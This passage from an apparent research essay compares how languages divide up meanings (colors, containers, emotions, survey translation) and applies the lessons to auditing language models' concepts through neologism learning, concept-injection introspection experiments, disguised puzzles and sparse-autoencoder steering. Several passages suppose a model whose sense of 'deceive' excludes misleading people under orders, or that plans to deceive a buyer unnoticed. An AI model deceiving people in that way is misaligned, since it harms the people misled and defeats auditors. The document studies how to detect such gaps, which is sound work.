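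The anthropologist John Lucy objected that, in the early work, the investigator decided which color each category "counted as", which would build agreement into the results. (An English label on a model's feature can do the same.) The rotation test avoids this problem because it uses only the positions of the chips, so nobody has to match a category to an English word. Kay and Cook acknowledge that a few languages break the general tendencies. They also report that best examples vary more among speakers of one language than between languages.

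### Russian blues

English has one basic word for blue, while Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue). They might therefore see blues differently from English speakers, or they might see the same colors and only talk about them differently.

Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, showed people three blue squares and asked which of the bottom two was identical to the top one. When the shades were close, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds on average if the bottom squares had different Russian names, and 1,288 if they had the same name. This speed advantage disappeared when they silently rehearsed a string of digits during the task, but not when they held a spatial pattern in memory. English speakers had no such advantage in any condition. Winawer and colleagues concluded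 that language affects even simple color comparisons while people are looking at the colors and making the comparison.

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, suspected a simpler cause, that slow responses to dark pairs might have raised the average response time for squares with the same name. Dark blues on a light background are harder to tell apart than light blues, and each pair of colors had appeared in only four trials. They repeated the task with more trials and found no speed advantage at the boundary between the two blues, though their monitor could not reproduce five of the original 20 shades. Russian speakers did show a speed advantage at the boundary between light blue and green.

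A later study of brain responses supports this. Earlier researchers had reported that Greek speakers, who also have two basic words for blue, show a stronger brain response to a change between light and dark blue than to one between light and dark green, even before they pay attention to the change. Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, traced this response to differences in contrast and found no reliable difference between blues and greens that the words could explain.

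Words may still help people remember colors. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* reviews experiments in which people saw a color briefly and then had to pick it out of a pair. English speakers did better when one color was green and the other blue, and Berinmo speakers did better when the two colors had different names in Berinmo. But people can do this by remembering the name along with the color, so the result isn't evidence that they perceive the colors differently.

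English has no separate basic words for light and dark blue, but English speakers can still draw the Russian distinction when asked. Winawer and colleagues had both groups divide the 20 shades into light and dark, and the average boundary fell at 8.7 for Russian speakers and 8.6 for English speakers.

Boundaries between word meanings can also move during a test. When Martinovic and colleagues showed Russian speakers mostly light shades, the boundary between the two blues shifted towards the lighter end, but the one between light blue and green did not move. An auditor who uses a graded series of cases to find where "deceive" stops applying could cause a similar shift. After a run of flagrant lies, a seller who merely keeps quiet may seem honest. The auditor can prevent this with a model by presenting each case in a separate conversation. With human respondents, the auditor can vary the mix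 of cases and check whether the boundary moves.

### Languages that cut across each other

Zuni uses one word for two colors that English separates, and English uses one word for two that Russian separates. In these cases, one language's categories fit roughly inside the other's, but sometimes neither set fits inside the other. Melissa Bowerman and Soonja Choi found a well-known example in the words that English and Korean speakers use for putting things together. English speakers say "in" when something ends up inside a container and "on" when it ends up on a surface or around the outside of something. The Korean verb *kkita* covers tight fits of both kinds, and other verbs cover the loose ones.

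| | Loose fit | Tight fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside** | An apple into a bowl: "in", *nehta* | A cassette into its case: "in", *kkita* |
| **On or around** | A cup onto a table: "on", *nohta* | A cap onto a pen: "on", *kkita* |

A cassette going into its case is a good example of both "put in" and *kkita*, but translating *kkita* as "put in" would be wrong for a cap going onto a pen.

In 1999, Choi, Bowerman and two colleagues tested children between 18 and 23 months old on cases where "in" and *kkita* differ. The children watched two films side by side, such as rings going tightly onto a pole and rings going into a basket, while hearing "in" or *kkita*. Children learning English looked longer at the basket, and children learning Korean looked longer at the pole. So children pick up their own language's grouping before many of them can say the words.

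English speakers seem to start out distinguishing tight fits from loose ones, and they may never lose the distinction entirely. Susan Hespos and Elizabeth Spelke reported in 2004 that five-month-old babies from English-speaking homes noticed when a loose fit followed a series of tight ones, although English has no everyday verb for the difference. English-speaking adults mostly ignored the difference when they judged how similar two fits were. A grouping that a language doesn't name can therefore be easy to perceive and still have little effect on what people say.

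### Different names for the same objects

"Knowing versus Naming", a 1999 study by Barbara Malt and colleagues, most clearly separates names from other judgments. They showed speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentinian Spanish photographs of 60 household containers and asked them to name each one. English speakers mostly used "jar", "bottle" and "container". Chinese speakers called 40 of the objects *píng*, a word that covers most of the English bottles and jars. Spanish speakers used about fifteen names. Objects that shared a name in one language could have several in another, and vice versa, so the groupings did not simply fit inside one another.

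The participants also sorted the photographs into piles by the objects' similarity in appearance, in use or overall. The three groups largely agreed, with correlations of around 0.9 for overall similarity. Ameel, Storms and colleagues found the same difference between naming and sorting in Belgians who spoke only Dutch or only French, so the result probably doesn't depend on comparing distant cultures.

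Malt and colleagues attribute the difference to each language's history. Speakers give a new object an existing name because it resembles something with that name, or because a manufacturer markets it under that name, and the convention persists. A plastic bear that holds honey and a glass vessel that holds wine may end up with the same name through a chain of such extensions, even though people don't consider them very similar.

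A speaker's words don't always show which things the speaker sees as similar. A Chinese speaker who calls both a jam jar and a wine bottle *píng* may still see them as different. Similarly, a model may never use the word "deception" for misleading someone under orders, yet still represent it as very similar to other deception. The fault would then be in how the model maps its representations to English, and an auditor might find the missing cases by looking for similar activations.

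Even when two sortings correlate at 0.9 over all pairs of 60 objects, they can disagree consistently about a few of the objects. Similarity is also not the same as membership in a category. An auditor who has to rely on a model's answers needs to know how the model uses a word, so a difference in naming alone can make an answer misleading, even if everything underlying the names is shared.

### Which words vary most

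Experiments with photographs can cover only a few dozen objects. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. A program calculated a list of numbers, called a word vector, for each word from the contexts in which it appears in that language's Wikipedia. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

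To compare an English word with its French translation, the method finds the word's 100 closest neighbors in English and records how similar each is to it. It then takes the French translations of the neighbors, records how similar each is to the French word, and computes the correlation r between the two sets of numbers. It does the same starting from French. The alignment of the pair is the average:

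a = ½ (r_English→French + r_French→English)

For "beautiful", the closest neighbors in English are "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). Their French translations have similarities of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 to "beau". On these three neighbors alone, the correlation between the English and French similarities is about 0.16.

When Thompson and colleagues compared vectors from two collections of English text, English words scored only 0.53 on average, so perfect alignment between languages is not a realistic target. Number words, words for times such as "week", and words for close relatives scored highest across languages, from 0.49 to 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32, "water" 0.28, "move" 0.14, and "feather" and "branch" 0.12. The high-scoring words belong to small, tightly organised systems, where relations such as the one between "five" and "ten" leave little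 room for variation.

Thompson and colleagues found no link between how concrete a word is and how well its meaning aligns across languages. But Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones across 35 languages. Both groups found that alignment falls as geographical and cultural distance grows, so random error alone can't explain the low scores.

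The scores are rough for single words, though. For 201 Dutch and English translation pairs, the computed alignment had a correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings of similarity. The correlation rose to 0.60 when Thompson and colleagues averaged by subject area. The method also can't separate what a word means from what people write about the thing. If one country's encyclopedia discusses dogs mainly as hunters and another's discusses them mainly as pets, the score for "dog" will fall even if both words apply to the same animals. Quine's linguist had similar trouble separating the meaning of a word from what speakers know about rabbits and the flies that accompany them.

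Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, covered far more languages by using a different kind of evidence, cases in which a language has one word for two concepts. Persian, for instance, has a single word for grief and regret, and a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has a single word for grief and anxiety. Jackson and colleagues collected such cases for 24 emotion concepts from 2,474 languages and worked out which emotions form clusters in each of 20 language families.

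Jackson and colleagues compared the clusters of pairs of language families with an index that is 0 when the families agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The average was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colors. Sparse data can lower the index artificially, but when they kept only the comparisons that passed a stricter test, emotions still scored only 0.22, against 0.41 for colors. For example, anxiety is close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages.

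The families share only coarser distinctions. They nearly always separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, though some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love. They also separate agitated states from calm ones. Sharing a word is an indirect sign of similar meaning, and Thompson and colleagues found that their own measure explained 6.5 times as much of the variation in the Dutch and English ratings as a measure based on shared words. The contrast between emotions and colors is more convincing than either number, because Jackson and colleagues used the same method for both.

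This suggests how to check a reader that describes an activation as "anxiety". Examples that contrast anxious people with happy or relaxed ones test only the part of the meaning that nearly all languages share. To find out whether the description fits anxiety specifically, researchers have to include examples of fear, guilt and anger, which are also unpleasant, agitated states.

### Back-translation

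A survey question that changes meaning in translation can make countries appear to differ when they don't. The traditional safeguard is back-translation, which the psychologist Richard Brislin recommended in 1970. One bilingual person translates the questionnaire, another translates it back without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches omissions and obvious mistakes, and it lets researchers check a translation into a language they don't know.

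Back-translation misses errors on which both translators agree. Thompson and colleagues mention that "impressed" is clearly positive in English, while its Italian equivalent, "impressionato", is more negative. Two translators who learned the same dictionary pair would turn "impressed" into "impressionato" and back again, so the result would match the original. The second translator can also hide the first one's mistake by correcting it. If the first translates "feeling blue" word for word, the second may recognise the English idiom and restore it, even though the literal translation would have puzzled a reader who knows no English. And a good free translation can look like a mistake because it comes back in different words.

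A natural language autoencoder has the same weakness, since its two models can use a word in the same unusual sense and still get a high reconstruction score. To catch shared mistakes, survey researchers now usually add a review by several translators and interviews in which respondents explain in their own words what they took a question to mean. The interviews show how ordinary readers understand the question, which the round trip does not test.

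### Measurement invariance

Statisticians look for changes of meaning in the answers themselves. Suppose several questions all measure one trait, such as trust in government. The usual model of a respondent's answer x to one of them is

x = τ + λη + ε

Here η is the respondent's level of the trait, λ is how much the answer rises for each unit of the trait, τ is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and ε is random error. A question has measurement invariance if τ and λ are the same in every group, so that people with the same level of trust give the same answer on average, whatever their language.

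Researchers check this in stages. They first test whether the same questions belong together in each group, then require λ to be equal, and finally require τ to be equal too, checking whether each added requirement makes the model fit the data noticeably worse. If λ is equal, researchers can compare how the trait relates to other things, such as age. To compare the groups' averages, they also need τ to be equal. Large surveys often fail that last stage. Eldad Davidov found in 2008 that the European Social Survey's questions about personal values passed the weaker tests in 20 countries but not the strictest one.

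The test can detect a translation difference that affects one question, but not one that affects every question equally. Suppose λ is 1 for all questions and τ is 3, except for one question in country B, where a slightly warmer translation raises τ to 3.5. On that question, people with a trust level of 1 will answer 4 in country A and 4.5 in country B. Researchers can detect the problem because the gap appears only there. If every question in country B had the warmer wording, all the answers would rise by half a point, and the model would fit perfectly with a higher trust level in country B.

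Invariance tests can thus detect a shift that affects some items more than others, but not one that affects all items equally. An auditor could test a model in a similar way, using cases about sales in place of respondents. The auditor would ask people and the model whether the seller in each case deceived, misled or was unfair to the buyer. If only "deceive" had shifted in meaning, the model's answers about that word would stand out from its other answers, but the test would miss the same shift in all three words.

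### Anchoring vignettes

To detect a shift that affects all the questions, researchers need a reference point outside them that is the same for everyone. In "Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research" (2004), Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues proposed using short descriptions of imaginary people for this purpose. They had asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican ones, although Mexico had recently voted its long-ruling party out of office and China held no competitive national elections.

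The respondents also used the same scale to rate several imaginary people described in vignettes. One of these people lacks clean drinking water, can't vote, and believes that nobody in government cares. More than 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves as having less say than this person. When King and colleagues took the vignette ratings into account, the order of the two countries reversed.

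The simplest version of the correction needs no statistics. Suppose a survey asks workers in two countries how much say they have in decisions at work, from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal), and everyone answers 3. They also use this scale to rate Ana, whose manager ignores all her suggestions, and Ben, whose manager adopts about half of his.

| | Own rating (y) | Ana (z₁) | Ben (z₂) | Corrected score (C) |
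|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Country B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The corrected score C records where a person's own rating, y, falls relative to their ratings of the vignettes, z₁ for Ana and z₂ for Ben. C is 1 if y is below z₁, 2 if y equals z₁, 3 if y is between z₁ and z₂, 4 if y equals z₂, and 5 if y is above z₂. Workers in country A rate themselves above Ben, so their C is 5. Workers in country B rate themselves between Ana and Ben, so their C is 3. Workers in country A therefore have more say, although both groups gave themselves a rating of 3, since people in country A give lower numbers for the same situation. C only ranks people, so the difference between 5 and 3 doesn't measure how much more say workers in country A have.

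The correction assumes that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for Ana and Ben, which is false if they are more modest about themselves. It also assumes that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way. In a country where managers rarely ask for suggestions, Ben may seem remarkably influential for reasons that the description leaves out. The vignettes need translating too, but a sentence about what a manager did is usually easier to translate than "a great deal of say".

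Vignettes can also help distinguish a different use of the scale from a different sense of the word. Suppose people rate the deceptiveness of a small omission at 3 out of 10 and that of an outright lie at 8, while a model rates them at 5 and 9. A correction like King's can allow for the model's higher numbers. Now suppose the seller tells the same outright lie on an employer's orders. People still rate it well above the omission, but the model rates it at 2. No adjustment of the scale can reconcile these answers, because the model ranks the cases differently.

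## Experiments in which the researchers chose the concept

Researchers who study models can choose a word or an internal state, put it into a model, ask the model about it, and compare the answer with what they put in. Fieldworkers and survey researchers, by contrast, infer what a word means from how people use it, and can check the inference only against more usage.

### Teaching a model a new word

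Before a language model processes a word, it looks up a list of numbers for that word, called its embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, by training only an embedding for each one. This method, neologism learning, applies the proposal that people should coin words for model concepts.

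The new words get their meaning from examples. In each example, the researchers added "Give me a ___ answer" to a question, with the new word in the blank, and supplied one answer of the kind they wanted and an ordinary answer to avoid. Training then adjusted the new word's embedding until the model favored the wanted answers. Each word had 2,100 examples, none of which stated what the wanted answers had in common.

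Hewitt and colleagues trained seven words like this and tested them on 100 other questions. Their score is the share of a gap that the word closes:

(x − b) / (t − b)

Here b is the measurement for the model's default answers, t for the training examples, and x for the answers to requests that contain the new word. For example, Gemma's default answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. Including the word in requests closed 98% of that gap, so those answers averaged about two sentences.

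They then asked Gemma what the words meant, which they call self-verbalization. Sometimes they asked for synonyms. They also asked Gemma twelve open questions, such as what responses of this kind are like, and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into one long description. To check the results, they used plug-in evaluation, in which they replaced the new word in the request with the synonym or the description and measured how much of the gap this closed.

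| Trained on | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Overuse of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

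The long descriptions worked almost as well as the words themselves, although nobody had described the words to Gemma. Single synonyms worked much less well, and how sensible a synonym looked was a poor guide to how well it worked. For example, asking for a "detailed" answer made Gemma's answers slightly shorter, even though "detailed" is a reasonable synonym for the long-answer word.

Some of the stranger synonyms may be left over from the start of training. Each new embedding begins as a copy of an existing word's embedding, and the wrong-answer word began as "single". Its synonyms were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The short-answer word began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The refusal word also began as "single" but ended up with "unproductive" and "nonfunctional", so training can replace the starting sense. But Gemma could apparently use a new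 word almost exactly as intended while giving synonyms for the word its embedding was copied from. Repeating the training from a different starting word would show whether the synonyms change.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tried the method on another model, Mistral 7B. Their word for answers under 50 words closed 95.5% of the gap, and their word for answers suited to schoolchildren closed 69.2%. The model's synonyms mostly made sense, such as "brief" for the first word and "childlike" for the second. But it also gave "momentary" and "fleeting" for the first, which describe short times rather than short texts. When Park and colleagues asked it to describe the schoolchildren word, it sometimes used invented words such as "poornessily". They suspect these were attempts to write the new word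 itself.

### The word "lack"

The idea of plug-in evaluation came from an informal experiment. Hewitt and colleagues had trained a new word to mean single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. One of them, "lack", looked like a mistake, but adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to a single sentence. Its recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same instruction cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never had the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

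Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a description that looks odd or unrelated to people but reliably produces the behavior in models. The term may overstate the difference between people and models, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing. Researchers could test this by giving people the same request. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so the effect may also depend on something in their training that other companies' models don't share.

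According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's own account of the work, "lack" describes the new word better than the researchers' label, "single-sentence", does. Gemma writes more tersely when given "lack" or the new word than when asked in plain English for a single-sentence answer. The training examples were terse as well as one sentence long, and Gemma seems to have learned both properties.

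### A description that works and is still wrong

The long description of the word trained on wrong answers has the highest score in the table, 127%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how wrong the answers were from 1 to 10, and the training examples averaged 7.6. A score of 127% corresponds to a rating of about 9.3, so the description made Gemma's answers more wrong than the training examples.

Yet the description has little to do with being wrong. In one reply, Gemma described the answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", with cut-off sentences and missing words. Gemini's summary is an instruction to be unhelpful and brief, or to reply with a random word or a string of characters. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is also a wrong answer, but it is complete, coherent and meaningful. The description leaves out this most ordinary kind of wrong answer and would also fit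 a correct answer that breaks off halfway.

Plug-in evaluation measured only whether answers were wrong, so it could not reveal the problem. A high score shows that a description is enough to produce the behavior, but a description that covers a different set of answers might score just as well. The researchers could have compared the answers produced by the new word with those produced by the description on a second measure, such as the share of complete sentences. If the new word also makes Gemma write broken sentences, the description is fair and "wrong answers" is too loose a name for what the word means. If the new word produces fluent falsehoods, the description is mistaken.

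The questions may also have affected the replies. Each one included the usual request, "Give me a ___ answer", to make sure that the word had its trained effect. A model asked for a wrong answer may also give a wrong description of the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect a similar problem with the word for overusing "like", where Gemini may have relied on how often Gemma wrote "like" in its replies instead of what Gemma said about the word. It would be safer to show Gemma two prewritten answers, one complete but false and the other correct but cut off, and ask which is the ___ answer. Gemma could then respond to a minimal pair, like those fieldworkers use, without having to produce a ___ answer itself.

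### A new word for something people cannot see

Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together: one for short answers, one for answers with many numbers, and one for "likely" answers, which Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer. No reader could recognise this last property just by reading an answer. The "likely" word worked 67% of the time, whereas putting five examples in the prompt instead produced a likely answer only 28% of the time.

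However, short answers are often likely ones, so the model might have learned "short" under another name. The results for single words fit that suspicion. Asking for a short answer produced a likely one 72% of the time, slightly more often than asking for a likely answer did. Combining the words helps to separate the two meanings:

| Request | Short | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| A likely answer | 63% | 67% |
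| An answer with many numbers | 5% | 10% |
| A likely answer with many numbers | 4% | 24% |

In the last two rows, hardly any answers are short, but adding "likely" still raises the share of likely answers from 10% to 24%. The word therefore does more than shorten answers. But its effect is much smaller in these rows, so brevity probably accounts for part of what the model learned.

### Planting a concept in the activations

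In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic injected concepts into a model's activations. For each of 50 words, he recorded the activation that follows the prompt "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations at one layer. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought", and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report noticing something before it mentioned the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already started writing about bread could infer from its own text that the injected concept is bread.

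Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Lindsey checked several simpler explanations. One test was whether an injection makes a model say yes to anything. The same injections did not produce more yeses to unrelated questions whose usual answer was no. Another was whether the model said yes only because that answer let it go on to mention the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey told the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread either way, and it still detected 18% of the injections.

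Random directions had to be much stronger before the model detected any of them, and even then it detected only 9 out of 100. The words that models gave for directions without a known meaning followed no pattern, and included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the models confabulated these words, though the detection itself may have been genuine. He also suspects that they confabulated details in successful answers. When he planted a pattern taken from text in capital letters, the model correctly connected it with shouting but also called it "overly intense", which the experiment could not confirm.

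### Noticing a concept and naming it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen and Llama. Qwen detected up to 53.9% of the injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 13.9% of the injected concepts correctly. The highest figures for Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, which had none.

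Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple". Its other wrong guesses also tended to be pleasant and concrete, regardless of which concept the researchers had planted. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and then guess. They compare this to a theory in psychology that people often make up reasons for their own behavior after the fact.

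The researchers could also change how often Qwen named the concept correctly, with a smaller effect on how often it noticed the injection. In one version, they made the model appear to have said the concept word ("Bread.") earlier in the conversation. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and noticing by at most 11.4. In another version, they stopped the injection just before the model began its answer. Qwen noticed about as many injections as before, but when the injection was in a later layer, it mentioned the injected concept much less often. Correct names therefore seem to come largely from steering, which pushes the model to talk about bread whether or not it has recognised anything.

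Even testing whether a model notices an injection requires careful controls. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to answer that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald then focused on layers where this happened less. With an injection at one of these layers, the model still answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to answer yes doesn't fully explain those reports.

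Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the two abilities inside Gemma 3 27B. The model noticed injections best in its middle layers, while naming improved towards the late ones. They also found features that normally push the model to answer "No". An injection suppresses these features, which lets the model say yes. When the researchers returned the features to their normal activity, noticing fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming, which they measured separately by starting the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

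A model may name a planted concept correctly in most trials partly because it often gives that answer anyway. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Introspection* that a Qwen model identified "programming" in 99.7% of the trials in which they had planted it, but also chose it an average of 43.0% of the time when they had planted something else. The model identified "love" in only 38.9% of trials, but it chose "love" 8.1 times as often when that was the planted concept as when it wasn't. The answer "love" is therefore better evidence of what was planted than the answer "programming". Lederman and Mahowald object that steering alone could raise the probability of the planted word in this experiment.

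*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) separates the two effects in models that accept images as well as text. With the same injection, Gemma 3 27B named the concept 31.3% of the time when asked about its thoughts and 3.3% under steering alone. This is good evidence that Gemma's correct answers don't come only from steering. But no other model that followed the steering-only prompt showed the same advantage. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of the injections but named the concept in only 3.3%, fewer than under steering alone.

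Researchers also disagree about what noticing consists of. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections accurately, but asks whether they represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity and then report it. Training can improve both detection and naming. Macar and colleagues cite a model that other researchers trained for the task, which detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts that were not in its training. Such training also teaches the model which word goes with which state, so the names would have whatever meaning the training labels gave them.

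Most of the errors in these experiments look like confabulation rather than concept mismatch. A model with a shifted sense of "bread" might confuse bread with cake, but it would not answer "apple" for volcanoes, secrecy and bread alike. The closest example of confusion between related concepts is in *Latent Introspection*, where the model sometimes identified the planted concept "fear" as "death".

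### Familiar words with new meanings

A model can also give a familiar word a new meaning during a task. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied this with Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks with four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack). In the disguised version, other words replace the names of the actions and of states such as "on the table". The prompt still gives the full rules, so a model can work out that "attack", for instance, now means "pick up".

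The model QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles. On the disguised ones, its accuracy ranged from 0.05 to 0.47 across the researchers' main sets of names, although the logic was identical. These are some of the results, including three from additional sets:

| Words for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 0.47 |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 0.33 |
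| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 0.29 |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 0.27 |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 0.14 |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 0.07 |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 0.05 |

(One set of random letters reached 0.65, but the model recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, so the researchers left that set out of their main analysis.)

Kharlapenko and colleagues think that words from one coherent subject, such as gardening or law, keep their old meanings more strongly. The cooking words don't fit this explanation well, since the model did about as well with them as with invented words. Direct conflict between the old and new meanings may also matter. "Release" stands for picking up and "grasp" for putting down, the reverse of their normal usage. Similarly, the gardening word "plant" stands for picking up, although planting puts something into the ground.

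The researchers also tracked the activations for the action words as the model reasoned. To isolate what was specific to each action, they subtracted the average over all four actions. At first, the activations for "attack" in one version of the puzzle had little in common with those for "illuminate" in another, although both words meant "pick up". They became more similar until about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) into the reasoning. The activations for words with different meanings remained less similar.

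To test whether this change helped, Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged the late representations of each action over all the disguises and added them at an early stage of new puzzles. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points on average at the layers where the effect was clearest. Adding random directions at one of those layers didn't help. In a smaller test, they gave each action the representation of a different action, and accuracy also rose in later layers, which they can't fully explain. The evidence that the representations change is therefore stronger than the evidence that this change is what lets the model solve the puzzles.

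The study complicates the advice to question a model in fresh conversations. If a company's instructions or a long stretch of reasoning has given "deceive" a special meaning, a new conversation will test only the default meaning. An auditor can instead copy the original conversation up to the relevant point and put each question to a separate copy. Defining "deceive" at the start of a conversation may not be enough. QwQ had exact rules for "plant" and "harvest" and still failed 95% of the puzzles that used them.

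### Labels that fit the texts but not the effects

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the texts that activate a feature predict what steering with it will do. They generated sentences with four known properties: active or passive voice, present or past tense, positive, neutral or negative sentiment, and subject area. Most features of their sparse autoencoders responded to only one of the properties, but steering with the best feature for one property often changed others too. Each property was also spread over many features, and detecting it as well as possible generally took about ten features.

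*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows how a label can miss an effect entirely. Researchers often check a label by steering with one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a grid of conditions, varying the strength and comparing single features with groups of features and random directions.

In the small model Gemma 2 2B, one feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" and comparisons to humans. When the researchers asked the model questions such as what fascinated it, 97.2% of its answers contained a disclaimer about being an AI. Steering against the feature reduced this to 61.1%, as expected from the label. The text stayed fluent, but every answer was now written in the first person plural ("we"), up from 5.6%, a change that nothing in the label suggests.

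A feature with a similar label in Qwen3 1.7B provides less convincing evidence. Strengthening a disclaimer feature should produce more disclaimers, but they became rarer whether the researchers strengthened the feature or weakened it. At moderate strength, the answers took on a contemplative voice, but most also became repetitive. Only 12 of 96 passed the test for repetition and variety, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so part of the change came from the model breaking down. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features and found no further clear case, so they don't estimate how common such features are.

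Features can also have joint effects that none of their labels describe. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three Qwen features with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tire intact. When they suppressed all three at the same setting, 7 of 72 answers kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes in place of the content. This happened in none of 360 answers when they suppressed other groups of three features.

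Despite these results, "AI self-disclaimer" may correctly describe when the feature is active. Steering can push a model into states that ordinary text would never produce, and its behavior in those states may be weak evidence of what the feature normally does. The researchers also based the labels on their own samples, and a larger collection of texts might have included the "we" voice. But activating texts are evidence only about what a feature tracks. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know what a text is about, while a developer who steers with the feature has to measure its effects separately.

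### What a planted concept cannot show

Suppose again that a model uses "deceive" only for misleading people against instructions. A researcher records the model's activation for "Tell me about deception", injects it, and asks what the injected thought is about. The model replies "deception", and the trial counts as a success. But the activation came from the model's own use of the word, so the model has only matched its own concept with its own label. The experiment can't reveal that the concept excludes misleading people under orders. Back-translation similarly misses a mistake that both translators make. Concept injection can establish that an answer depends on the state it describes, but not that the words in the answer mean what they mean to humans.

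Neologism learning is more useful here because the researchers choose the cases. They could train a new word on stories in which someone misleads another person, with stories about misleading someone under orders as examples to avoid. They would then know how the new word differs from "deceive", and could see whether the model's description mentions the exception. If the model just said "deceptive", they would know that this way of asking had failed. They could then run the same test on an activation oracle or any other reader. Examples never completely determine a word's meaning, as the terse single sentences showed, so the researchers would also have to check which cases the word covers after training.

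Even a perfect result with planted concepts might not carry over to concepts that a model forms on its own. Models seem to notice an injected concept because it is strong and unrelated to the conversation. A model that notices an injected concept of bread might not notice its own plan to deceive a buyer, because that plan would fit a conversation about selling a car. Lindsey still chose the word in a later test, but came closer to a natural case by telling models to think about it, for example "aquariums", while they copied out an unrelated sentence. The models' activations moved towards the pattern for that word without any injection.

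Researchers can train a concept into a model only if they can already specify it. They could train the word for "likely" answers, even though no reader can recognise such answers, because Gemini could calculate the probabilities and pick out the examples. For a concept that a model has formed on its own, they have no list of correct examples and no program that can produce one. They have to start from an activation and rely on the model or a reader to describe it.

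## Testing tools that describe activations in text

Nobody knows the correct English description of an activation, so developers can't train a tool on a large set of correct descriptions. An activation oracle learns instead from questions whose answers people can work out from the surrounding text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need answers, because a computer can score any description by how well a second model rebuilds the activation from it. That score measures how much information the description carries, but not whether its words have their usual human meanings.

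### How a natural language autoencoder learns

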